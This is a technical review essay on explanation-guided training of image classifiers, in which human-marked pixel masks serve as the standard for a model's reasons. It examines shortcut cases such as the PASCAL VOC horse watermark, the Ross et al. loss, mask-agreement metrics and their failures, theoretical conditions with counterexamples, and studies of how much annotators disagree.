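# User-marked pixels as the standard for a model's reasons: the assumption, its failures and its effect on measured gains

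## How a marked region becomes the standard for a model's reasons

Ordinary training teaches an image classifier from labelled pictures but does not control which pixels it relies on. Explanation-based correction (also called explanation-guided learning, model guidance or attention supervision) is a family of training methods that adds this control. A person marks the pixels that a prediction should rely on, or must not rely on, and training adjusts the model until a heatmap of its estimated reasons fits the marks. Researchers often use the same fit to evaluate the corrected model. They take a good fit as evidence that the model now has the right reasons, but it is evidence only if the person marked the right pixels.

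### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

A comparison on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, shows the worry behind these methods most clearly. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Across all 20 classes, the network led by about 12 points in average precision, which measures how reliably a model ranks pictures of a class above the rest. On horses it led by only 81.60% to 80.45%, so horses looked like a relative strength of the older model. But heatmaps showed that while the network responded to the horse, the Fisher vector model responded to the bottom-left corner, where some of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

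In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found the tag on about a fifth of the horse images and edited pictures to test its effect. Cutting the tag out sharply weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they test whether changing the suspected cause changes the output.

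Test accuracy did not reveal any of this because the test photographs came from the same place as the training photographs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tag to the photo site Flickr, where a program crawled the benchmark's pictures and where horse pictures very often had a watermark. A tag that predicts "horse" in one half of such a collection predicts it just as well in the other half. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, or a confounder, because it predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Accuracy falls only on pictures from other sources, which a benchmark usually doesn't include.

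### Attribution maps

A heatmap like the one that exposed the tag is called an attribution map. An explanation method computes it to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Papers often call this map the model's "attention", but it is different from the attention weights inside a transformer.

The simplest measure of a model's reasons is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. A computer can calculate it for every pixel at once, and large values mark the pixels whose change would move the prediction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built their correction method on input gradients in *Right for the Right Reasons*, but they concede that when a picture lies far from the model's decision boundary, gradients can be close to zero everywhere, even on pixels that matter a great deal.

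*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern, such as part of an object, at the places where it occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it into a single weight for that grid, and computes the weighted sum of the grids. It then sets negative values to zero to keep only what counts in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse. In the networks the paper describes, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

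Both maps are estimates. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drives the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it fits what people consider relevant. A map can be plausible without being faithful, for example if it highlights the horse when the model's output depends on the tag.

### The correction loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides correction into four steps: select, explain, obtain and revise. The procedure selects some pictures. The model predicts a label for each, and an explanation method draws the map. A user looks at the label and the map and marks pixels. The marks are then used in training, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the annotation budget runs out.

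*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes what the user does in three cases. If the label and the map both look right, the user does nothing. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the correct one and nobody acts on the map. If the label is right but the map is wrong, which is the case the loop is designed for, the user marks what the map wrongly highlights. Formally, a correction is the set of components that have weight in the explanation and that the user believes to be irrelevant.

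The marks can then enter training in two ways. The procedure can add counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the same label but random values in the marked pixels, so that those pixels stop predicting the label. Or it can add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

Schramowski and colleagues applied a penalty to the horse problem, using five PASCAL VOC classes and feedback on where the tag was. They simulated the user and assumed the corrections were correct and complete. Test accuracy was 78% without feedback. With it, accuracy fell to 73% and the maps no longer highlighted the tag. The model may have lost a shortcut that still works on the test photographs, or it may simply have got worse, so the evidence for success has to come from the maps.

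### The loss of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez

The penalty comes from Ross and colleagues, whose loss has three terms:

$$L=\underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}}$$

Here *n* runs over pictures, *k* over classes and *d* over a picture's input values, which for a grey image are its pixels. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where *y* is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the model's predicted probability. This term grows when the model gives the true class a low probability. The last term keeps the model's parameters *θ* small, a standard guard against overfitting.

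The middle term is new. *A* is a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever an annotator marked a pixel as irrelevant to that picture's label. The term takes the input gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over classes because this gave slightly more stable results, and multiplies it by *A* to remove the unmarked pixels. It then squares the remaining values and adds them up. Training can lower this sum only by shrinking the gradient at the marked pixels. The term vanishes if *A* is all zeros, which leaves ordinary training. If *A* is all ones, the model becomes less sensitive to every pixel, which can improve generalisation without any information from an annotator.

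The weight *λ*₁ sets how much the marks count. Such a weight is normally tuned for accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, the wrong setting scores best. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner whose shade identifies the digit in training but is random in the test. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training data and 55% on the test. With the patches marked in *A*, test accuracy returned to the level the same network achieves on clean digits.

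They define a model as right for the right reasons if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what domain experts know. If explanations faithfully describe the model, they argue, then making those explanations match domain knowledge should bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge. They used a soft penalty instead of deleting the marked pixels because human marks may be imprecise.

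### Penalty and reward

In this loss, *A* is an irrelevance mask, a map of pixels the prediction must not rest on. Ross and colleagues also considered rewarding attribution inside a relevance mask, which marks the pixels the prediction should rest on. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant pixel should be. Friedrich and colleagues add that a wrong reason is usually easier to name than a right one. Either strategy can fall short, because a model penalized for one wrong reason may come to rely on another, and a model rewarded for using the object may still use the shortcut too.

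Much of the later work starts from relevance masks, often bounding boxes, because boxes around objects take little effort to draw. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four losses that use such masks. The first extends the Ross penalty to other attribution methods and applies it to everything outside the box. The per-pixel cross-entropy loss only rewards attribution inside the box. The *L*₁ loss measures the distance between map and mask pixel by pixel, which favours a map that fills the whole box evenly and is empty elsewhere. The energy loss rewards the share of attribution that falls inside the box, regardless of how it is spread there.

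The extended penalty relies on a much stronger assumption than the original. In Decoy MNIST the marked pixels were known to mislead, whereas here a pixel counts as misleading because it lies outside a box that somebody drew to show where the object is. Sometimes there is a good reason to treat those pixels as misleading. In another experiment by Schramowski and colleagues, a network detected diseased sugar beet leaves partly from the nutrient gel under them, and the plant physiologist judged that relying on the background is always wrong. Her masks then outlined the leaf tissue. But a person can draw a bounding box around a boat without judging whether a network should rely on the water.

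### Scoring the map

Mask agreement is any score of how well an attribution map matches a relevance mask. Three are common. Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a yes-or-no region by means of a threshold. It then divides the number of pixels that region and mask share by the number of pixels in either:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap M|}{|S\cup M|}$$

where *S* is the region from the map and *M* the mask. The energy score needs no threshold. It is the share of all positive attribution that lies inside the mask:

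$$\text{energy}=\frac{\sum_{p\in M}a_p^+}{\sum_{p}a_p^+}$$

where $a_p^+$ is the positive attribution at pixel *p*. The pointing game looks at the single strongest pixel in the map and counts a hit if it falls inside the mask; the score over a set of pictures is hits divided by hits plus misses. For irrelevance masks there is the wrong-reason score, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced for a comparison of six correction methods. It measures how strongly the map is activated inside the region the prediction must not rest on, so lower is better.

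The pointing game and the energy score began as tests of explanation methods. *Score-CAM* (2019), which defined the energy version, reports that more than 60% of its maps' energy fell inside the object's bounding box and takes this as a sign of less noisy maps. That reading assumes that the model relies on the object, whereas using the score to grade the model assumes that the map is faithful. A recent survey, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), takes a higher energy score as a sign of both more model focus on the relevant region and higher fidelity of the explanation. The score alone cannot separate the two, because a low score may come from a model that relies on the background, a bad map of a model that relies on the object, or a mask that leaves out part of the evidence.

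### How often a model is "right for the right reasons"

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan explicitly move from scoring single maps to judging whole models. They compute IoU or the pointing game for every picture in a dataset and average the results. They report this average, which they call explanation alignment, next to accuracy as a measure of how often the model decides for the right reasons.

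The measure can find real problems without anyone having to suspect them beforehand. Bang and colleagues trained one digit classifier on pictures in which a coloured square gave the answer away and another on pictures in which the colours were random. Both scored above 98% on test pictures with the giveaway square. By the pointing game, the most important pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of cases for the model trained with random colours, but in only 4.8% for the other.

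But the "human explanation" in these averages is mostly not an explanation that any human gave. For the digits it is every pixel of the digit. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it is the bounding box of the object. For a task about whether people in celebrity photographs are smiling, it is a region around the mouth, and here the choice of mask decides the verdict. Bang and colleagues trained three smile classifiers with accuracies of 92% to 93% and scored each against several parts of the face. One of them had its most important pixel on the mouth in 0.2% of cases, on the nose in 54% and somewhere on the skin in nearly 100%. So this model is almost never right for the right reasons, or almost always, depending on which region one calls the reason. (Skin covers most of a face and is easy to hit, as Bang and colleagues point out.)

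The researchers also acknowledge other limits. Among 195 ImageNet models, some were accurate but poorly aligned, and others were well aligned but inaccurate. They suggest that a model can rely on a shortcut within the object itself, such as recognising apples only by their red colour. The scores also depend on the explanation method. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. The researchers still propose using the scores in training, so that developers can improve a model's reasons along with its answers.

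### A picture of 100 pixels

A small example shows what such scores reward. In a picture of 100 pixels, 20 hold real evidence for the label. A user draws a fairly accurate relevance mask of 15 pixels, of which 12 are evidence and 3 contain a watermark instead. Three hypothetical models each have a perfectly faithful map, with equal attribution on every pixel the model uses.

| The model relies on | IoU | Energy score | Pointing game |
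|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 evidence pixels | 12/23 ≈ 0.52 | 12/20 = 0.6 | depends on how ties break |
| only the 12 evidence pixels in the mask | 12/15 = 0.8 | 12/12 = 1.0 | hit |
| only the 3-pixel watermark | 3/15 = 0.2 | 3/3 = 1.0 | hit |

The model that uses all the evidence has the lowest energy score of the three, and the watermark reader has a perfect score. IoU penalizes the watermark reader, but only because the watermark is small compared with the mask, and it still ranks the model that ignores eight good pixels above the one that uses them. A wrong-reason score would reveal the reliance on the watermark if somebody had marked the watermark as irrelevant, but in this picture the user has marked it as relevant.

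The same numbers affect training, because the energy loss is the energy score with a minus sign. Training with this loss pushes the first model to stop using the eight pixels of evidence the user missed, and the loss is the same for the second and third models. The *L*₁ distance is 0.11 for the first model, 0.03 for the second and 0.12 for the third. It is also lower when a model drops the eight pixels, and it is nearly the same for the model that uses all the evidence and the one that uses none.

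Rao and colleagues used the energy score as both a training loss and an evaluation metric, with bounding boxes as the masks in both cases. The energy loss gave the best energy scores and the *L*₁ loss gave the best IoU, so the best correction depended on the metric. Testing on new pictures does not provide an independent check, because the new boxes follow the same drawing rule and leave out the same kinds of evidence.

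Schramowski and colleagues name two premises of the approach, that the explanations are faithful and that the user's feedback is too. What must hold for marked pixels to be the right reasons is a question for theory. Using the relevance mask as the standard assumes that everything inside it is a legitimate reason for the prediction and that nothing outside it is. The same mask is used to train and to evaluate the model, so if the model has learned the mask's mistakes, the evaluation counts them as correct.

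## Theory: what must hold for the marked pixels to be the right reasons

Unlike a shortcut, valid evidence predicts the label where people will use the model as well as in the training data. For a relevance mask to be the right reason for a prediction, five conditions must hold:

1. The mask contains all the valid evidence.
2. The mask contains no shortcut.
3. Good and bad reasons lie in different places, and do not differ only in colour, texture or number within the same pixels.
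4. The attribution map is faithful to the model.
5. What people use to recognise something is what the model ought to use.

### A counterexample to each condition

People rarely mark every useful pixel. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for models that answer questions about pictures, describes a model that answered correctly from the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. If the mask covered only the players, this would count as a wrong reason, although the court was just as diagnostic. Whether the court is valid evidence depends on how the model will be used, which cannot be determined from the training picture. For example, the court is a shortcut if the model must also identify the sport when people play it in a park.

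A mask can also include too much. Suppose a doctor draws a box around a mole and the box includes the end of a ruler. Somani and Prasad point out in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that attribution maps in medical imaging sometimes fall on patches, bubbles and ruler marks. If rulers predict cancer in the training data, a model that uses only the ruler can have all its attribution inside the box. A finer outline would solve this problem.

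Outlining the evidence cannot rule out a shortcut that occupies the same pixels. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a network on handwritten digits, with a different colour for each number. It reached 100% accuracy in training but 23% on test digits with other colours. When the network mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the nines' colour, the Grad-CAM map still fell on the digit, as it should.

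They also built a set of computer-drawn scenes in which one class always has a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training every such cube is grey. They gave a network exact outlines of the relevant objects and trained its maps to match. The maps moved to the right objects, but accuracy on test scenes without the shortcuts only rose from 70.34% to 70.77%. In a version with seven classes it rose more, from 84.50% to 89.26%, still well below the 96% on scenes with the shortcuts. A different kind of model, which first lists each object's attributes, could be given a rule that grey never matters, and this raised its accuracy on the cube class from 52.98% to 83.50%. The network needed information about colour, which a mask can't express. Masks have the same problem with number, because a model that should count cells may instead add up the dark area, using exactly the same pixels.

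Faithfulness can fail even when the penalty is zero. Suppose the shade *s* of a corner patch is always 0 or 1 in training, and the model's output contains the term 3*s*² − 2*s*³. The term's slope is 6*s*(1 − *s*), which is zero at both shades. The penalty of Ross and colleagues depends only on slopes at the training pictures, so this term adds nothing to it, yet switching the patch from shade 0 to shade 1 raises the term from 0 to 1.

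In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result for Gaussian processes, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. They showed that even when the slope along a shortcut is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut still changes the output. The minimum size of that change shrinks only as the functions become smoother. Heavy smoothing removes the problem, but it also makes the model respond less to valid evidence. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) therefore search near each picture, changing only the marked pixels, and penalise the largest gradient they find.

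The last condition is that the people marking the pixels know which cues the model uses. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call it an error to assume that classifiers rely on human-like features. In one of their experiments, non-experts had to predict how a model would classify leaves, a hard task for them. By the third session, participants who had trained without maps correctly predicted 78.6% of the model's answers. Those who had trained with maps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, predicted 86.3%. A control group that saw maps unrelated to the model reached 80.2%. So people learned cues from the SmoothGrad maps that they had not found on their own. If they had drawn relevance masks beforehand, they would probably have left those cues out.

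### Why outlines differ from decisive parts

An outline shows where an object is, whereas a classifier only needs whatever separates one class from another. Somani and Prasad give the example of a map that highlights an aeroplane's wings but not its body. On PASCAL VOC photographs, Grad-CAM maps covered only 50–60% of the object on average, measured against outlines drawn by SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model. Missing the body is a defect if the goal is to cut out the aeroplane, but not a defect in the classifier's reasons if the wings are enough to recognise it. IoU counts the missing body as an error in both cases.

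The background can also be better evidence than part of the object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) examines methods that try to locate objects with a model trained only on image labels, and its main example is a duck on a lake. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), a longer version, writes the problem as a ratio:

$$\alpha=\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}=\frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\left(\frac{p(\text{feet})}{p(\text{water})}\right)^{-1}$$

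If α is below 1, a patch of water is a better sign of a duck than a patch showing the duck's feet. For example, a collection might have 100 patches of webbed feet, 50 from duck pictures and 50 from goose pictures, and 1,000 patches of water, 700 from duck pictures. Then α is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Even a map that gave every patch its exact probability of coming from a duck picture would rank water above feet, so any threshold that kept the feet would also keep the water.

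Adding 1,000 patches of water from pictures without ducks fixes the problem by lowering *p*(duck | water) to 0.35, which reverses the ranking. This changes the evidence without changing the outline of the duck. A map that scores low against the outline may therefore be faithful to a model that has learned its training data correctly.

### What a mask score grades

Saporta and colleagues compared attribution maps with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays, found low overlap, and concluded that such maps are not reliable enough for medical imaging. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023), Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reply that such comparisons mainly evaluate the model.

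They trained a network to recognise lung conditions and then fine-tuned it in two ways, one that pushed its Grad-CAM attribution into the radiologists' masks and one that pushed it out of them. The hit rate is the score from the pointing game. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random picture with the condition above a random picture without it.

| Network | AUC, collapsed lung tissue | Hit rate | AUC, widened central chest | Hit rate |
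|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Pushed into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The explanation method is the same in every row, so the method alone cannot explain a low hit rate. The score measures the combination of model and method, and the results do not show that it *mainly* measures the model. In a larger comparison, Baniecki and colleagues combined three network architectures with four explanation methods and measured how far fine-tuning could move the energy score. The choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of architecture.

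The table also raises a problem for explanation-based correction. For the widened chest, two networks have the same AUC but hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00. The second network may have found equally good evidence outside the mask. Or fine-tuning may have changed the maps and left the reasons much as they were, since Baniecki and colleagues note that training can alter a map without any loss of performance. Either way, a hit rate of 0.93 doesn't establish that the first network has the right reasons.

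### The case for using masks anyway

Masks can supply information that labels lack. If every pneumonia X-ray in the training data has a certain hospital's tag, the labels don't distinguish a model that reads the tag from one that reads the lungs. Some methods against shortcuts avoid masks by comparing groups of pictures, but they need enough examples of the tag without the disease or the disease without the tag. Heo and colleagues point out that medical collections may not have them. Marking the tag as irrelevant directly rules out the model that reads it. If the tag recurs in a recognisable form, a program can often draw the masks, so this needn't take much work.

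The target also does not have to come from where people look. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, cite work on material cracks that derived its target maps from the stress field around the crack's tip. They think guiding attribution maps can be useful when the target matches the process that produced the data, but they object to accepting any plausible human mask as the truth.

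Baniecki and colleagues also recommend the comparison with masks when the aim is agreement with experts, and they want doctors to be careful when a cancer prediction relies on the background. A low score is then a reason to investigate, for example by editing the suspicious region and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Masks that are too small or too large

The two kinds of mask fail in different ways when annotators leave something out. A penalty on everything outside a relevance mask also punishes any valid evidence the annotator forgot. If the annotator forgets part of an irrelevance mask, the forgotten pixels go unpunished and the model can keep using that part of the shortcut. Marking too much reverses the two effects:

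| Error in the mask | Effect of the penalty | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance mask omits valid evidence | Model learns to ignore that evidence | Energy score rises as evidence is lost |
| Relevance mask includes a shortcut | Shortcut stays available | Energy score can be 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut |
| Irrelevance mask omits part of a shortcut | That part stays available | Wrong-reason score can be 0 while the model uses the rest |
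| Irrelevance mask includes valid evidence | Model learns to ignore that evidence | Wrong-reason score improves as evidence is lost |

The harm from an omission depends on redundancy and on the form of the loss. Part of a watermark may identify a class as well as the whole does, so marking 90% of it as irrelevant may achieve almost nothing. With relevance masks, redundancy helps, because if an annotator leaves out one of a horse's legs, the rest of the horse is probably still enough to identify it. The energy loss directly penalizes attribution to the omitted leg, whereas a loss that only rewards attribution inside the mask does not.

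A procedure that penalizes everything outside a relevance mask has to skip the penalty for unmarked pictures, because otherwise it would penalize every pixel. An empty irrelevance mask adds no penalty.

In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, about half of the non-cancerous pictures contain a colourful patch, which the irrelevance masks cover. Heo and colleagues state that the masks do not capture every misleading correlation. They suggest, for instance, that the pictures with patches may be easier to classify even without the patch, because they show the skin at a smaller scale. Scale isn't a region, so nobody could mark it. An ordinary network recognised 96.5% of the non-cancerous pictures with a patch and 55.9% of those without. The best of their combined methods raised these figures to 98.8% and 69.6%. The incomplete masks therefore helped, but a large gap remained, about 29 points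 compared with 41 before. Accuracy on the cancerous pictures fell from 79.6% to 70.4%.

### Two cues, one inside the mask

A small model shows why a better mask score can go with either better or worse accuracy. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two cues, one inside the relevance mask and one outside, and each equals the label plus independent normal noise with variance 1:

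$$x_{\text{in}}=y+\varepsilon_1,\qquad x_{\text{out}}=y+\varepsilon_2$$

A model that uses both cues adds them and answers with the sign of the sum. The sum is 2*y* plus noise with variance 2, so the model is right with probability Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%, where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. A model that uses only the inside cue is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%.

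If the outside cue reverses at test time, it becomes −*y* plus noise. The two labels in the sum then cancel, leaving only noise, so the model that uses both cues is right half the time.

| Outside cue at test time | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy with the inside cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Pure noise | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The attribution map, taken as the gradient of the sum, gives both cues equal weight, so the energy score is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. Correction raises the score from 0.5 to 1 in all three rows because the score depends only on the model and the mask. Accuracy falls by 8 points in the first row and rises by 34 in the last because the benefit of correction depends on what happens to the outside cue.

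If the outside cue keeps a fraction *c* of its strength, using both cues gives an accuracy of Φ((1 + *c*)/√2). This equals Φ(1), the accuracy without the outside cue, when *c* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Ignoring the outside cue therefore improves accuracy only if that cue loses more than about 59% of its strength. Dembinsky and colleagues summarise a similar pattern from work by Viviano and colleagues, whose trials included chest X-rays. In their summary, guidance could help when the test data had shifted and hurt when they had not.

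Finally, both cues can lie inside the mask, as a digit's shape and colour do. The energy score is then 1 for either model. If one cue reverses, the score stays at 1, but accuracy for the model that uses both cues still falls from 92.1% to 50%.

### What the ALIGN lemmas establish

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports ALIGN, a method that learns its masks during training, with a mathematical argument for good masks. It compares a model that can use the whole picture, one that uses all the relevant object pixels, and one that uses only some of those pixels.

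Their Lemma 4 covers data like the training data. It says that leaving out relevant features cannot lower the best achievable error. Write *o* for the object pixels and *s* for the subset that an incomplete mask keeps. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about the label into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid o)\mid s\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid o]\mid s\big)$$

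Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average label given the pixels the model receives, and its expected error is the label's remaining variance. Averaging both sides over all pictures shows that the best error with the subset equals the best error with all the object pixels plus a term that cannot be negative. That term is the error added by the missing pixels, and it is zero only if they do not change the best prediction. For the two cues above, the best squared error is about 0.23 with both and 0.45 with one, so losing one cue adds about 0.22. Hong and colleagues prove the same inequality for cross-entropy.

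The lemma is sound, but it concerns the best possible predictor. A real network trained on few pictures may do better without a weak, noisy feature. The proof also applies to features outside the object, such as water behind a duck or a tag in the corner. So on data like the training data, the best model that sees the whole picture is at least as good as the best model that sees only the object. Any advantage from ignoring the background has to come from new conditions or limited training data.

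Lemma 2 of Hong and colleagues covers new conditions. It assumes that the probability of the label given the object pixels is the same in the old and new data, and that labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the mean squared label also stays the same, the squared error changes by at most four times the change in the model's average output.

This bound is false as stated, as the two cues show. Suppose the model uses both and answers +1 or −1. The inside cue keeps its relation to the label, so the assumption holds. Because both labels are equally common, the average output is 0 before and after the outside cue reverses, so the bound allows no change in error. But the squared error rises from 0.31 to 2. The mistake in the proof is to bound the change in the average of label times output by the change in the average output alone. In this example, the average of label times output falls from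 0.84 to 0, while the average output stays at 0.

A model's error is the same in both settings if it ignores everything outside the mask and the object pixels and labels have the same joint distribution in both. This is why the inside cue scores 84.1% in every row above. The assumption about label probabilities is weaker because it allows the objects to change. For example, a new collection may show more animals at a distance, and the model will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores the background.

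Even the weaker assumption excludes some of the most important cases. In the scenes of Stammer and colleagues, a grey cube predicts its class in training but becomes much less predictive when the colours vary. The colour is part of the object's pixels, so the probability of the label given those pixels changes, and outlining the cube exactly does not prevent this.

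## Annotation studies: how far people agree on the relevant pixels

People who mark the relevant pixels in the same picture usually mark different regions, although the theory above treats a relevance mask as one fixed region. They may place an edge differently, include more or less of an object, or disagree about which evidence is enough. The marks also depend on the people's expertise and on how researchers collect them. No model's map can match every mask when the masks differ, so a low score against one person's mask may only mean that the map is closer to someone else's.

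### People sharpening a blurred picture

An early large study comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph with a question and asked them to sharpen the parts that helped to answer it by rubbing them with the mouse. Repeated rubbing made a place sharper. About 800 online workers produced maps for 58,475 picture-question pairs from the training set and 1,374 from the validation set. The relevant region changed with the question. In the same photograph, people sharpened the floor to identify the type of surface, and the player and racket to identify the game.

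Three people made maps for each validation pair. Das and colleagues reduced every map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells by intensity and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the cells rank in the same order, and 0 means the rankings have no relation.

| Compared with a person's map | All maps | Without centred maps |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |
| Best question-answering model | 0.264 | 0.114 |
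| Saliency model that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |

The model maps here are attention weights, which the network computes to set how much each part of the picture counts. They are not attribution maps, and a large weight does not guarantee that the answer depends on that part.

The saliency model predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. It scored far above the question-answering models without receiving the question, mainly because its maps and the human maps both concentrate on the centre. A fixed map with its peak in the middle, which uses neither the picture nor the question, had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, higher than that of the best question-answering model.

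To correct for this, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centred one. The saliency model's correlation with the remaining maps then fell below zero, while the best question-answering model kept a weak correlation of 0.114. This is some evidence that the question-answering model had learned which places matter for a question. But the remaining maps are an unusual selection, and without a figure for how well people agree on them, we can't tell how much of the original agreement of 0.623 came from a shared preference for the centre. The models are also old, but a baseline is still needed, because a mask score is hard to interpret without knowing what a map with no information about the task would score.

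### How much evidence is enough

Das and colleagues also explain why people could disagree even if none of them made a mistake. Suppose the question is which animal is in the picture, and the answer is a cat. If the cat's pixels are enough to answer, any larger region that contains them is enough too. The smallest sufficient region isn't well defined, because people will probably still recognise the cat if scattered pixels are blacked out. Somebody who marks the face and somebody who marks the whole animal may therefore both be correct.

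People can also choose different evidence. In *Revisit to Segment*, Yan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study models that outline whatever a question describes. One question asks which part of a person indicates their role in a festival. The reference mask covers the face, but most of the model's attempts included a large headdress. A majority vote over the attempts had an IoU of 11.5% with the reference. Yan and colleagues treat this as an error, although a headdress seems at least as good a sign of a festival role as a face.

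A question can also leave unclear how much of an object to mark. In two other examples from Yan and colleagues, one question could refer to a handrail or the whole railing, and another to a fan's control unit or only its knob. If the handrail makes up a fifth of the railing's pixels, a perfect outline of either scores 0.2 against the other. Yan and colleagues suggest comparing such answers with several masks that people have checked, because scoring against a single mask can penalise a reasonable alternative.

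### Errors in ordinary object masks

Some differences are mistakes or side effects of the drawing tool. COCO, the standard test for object detectors since 2014, contains 123,000 everyday photographs with 896,000 object masks. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of its masks and found several recurring errors.

Annotators clicked points around each object, and the tool joined them with straight lines, so the edges are coarse. The tool could not cut holes, so a mask for scissors includes the background visible through the handles. When one object partly covers another, some masks of the object behind leave out the one in front, and others include it. Some objects have no mask, and some masks cover several objects. The validation set also had 410 pairs of masks with an IoU above 0.8, often the same object under two labels, such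 as an armchair marked as both a chair and a couch.

Singh and colleagues corrected the masks with a segmentation model and checked the validation set by hand, increasing its masks from 36,781 to 40,689. They then retested fifty detectors. All of them scored higher, the best by 7.7 points of average precision, and their ranking changed. Models that draw sharp outlines gained most. This is partly to be expected if the old masks had unfairly lowered their scores, but the new masks come largely from a model that also draws sharp outlines, so the new standard may favour such models.

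Coarse mask edges probably matter less for attribution maps than for detectors. The median IoU between old and corrected masks was only slightly below 1, and each Grad-CAM cell covers many pixels. Unmarked objects are a more serious problem. If a photograph shows two dogs and the annotator outlined only one, the mask leaves out good evidence for "dog".

### Drawing, gaze and unblurring

The instructions and the equipment also affect what people mark. Das and colleagues tried three versions of their sharpening task and tested each by having a second group answer the questions using the sharpened pictures.

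| What the first group saw | Correct answers by the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture and the answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, the answer and the sharp original | 71.2% |
| (Second group saw the sharp original) | 80.0% |

People who weren't given the answer sometimes stopped sharpening the image too early. Someone counting players, for example, might sharpen an area with two of them, answer "two" and never find the third. Giving people the answer fixed this. Also showing them the original sharp image made the maps worse, and Das and colleagues think this is because people then had to imagine what someone without the original would need. A person who draws a relevance mask for explanation-based correction is in much the same position, since they see the sharp image and know the label.

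In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten online workers per picture to mark the areas that best explained the label, using a lasso tool, on 1,000 PASCAL VOC pictures and 100 from ImageNet. The researchers combined the ten drawings into a graded mask that gives more weight to pixels chosen by more workers. For animals and people, the workers tended to choose the face. The researchers then removed everything outside the object's exact outline to correct for unsteady hands. This also removed any background that a worker had marked on purpose, so the graded masks can't show whether people disagree about, say, the water around a boat.

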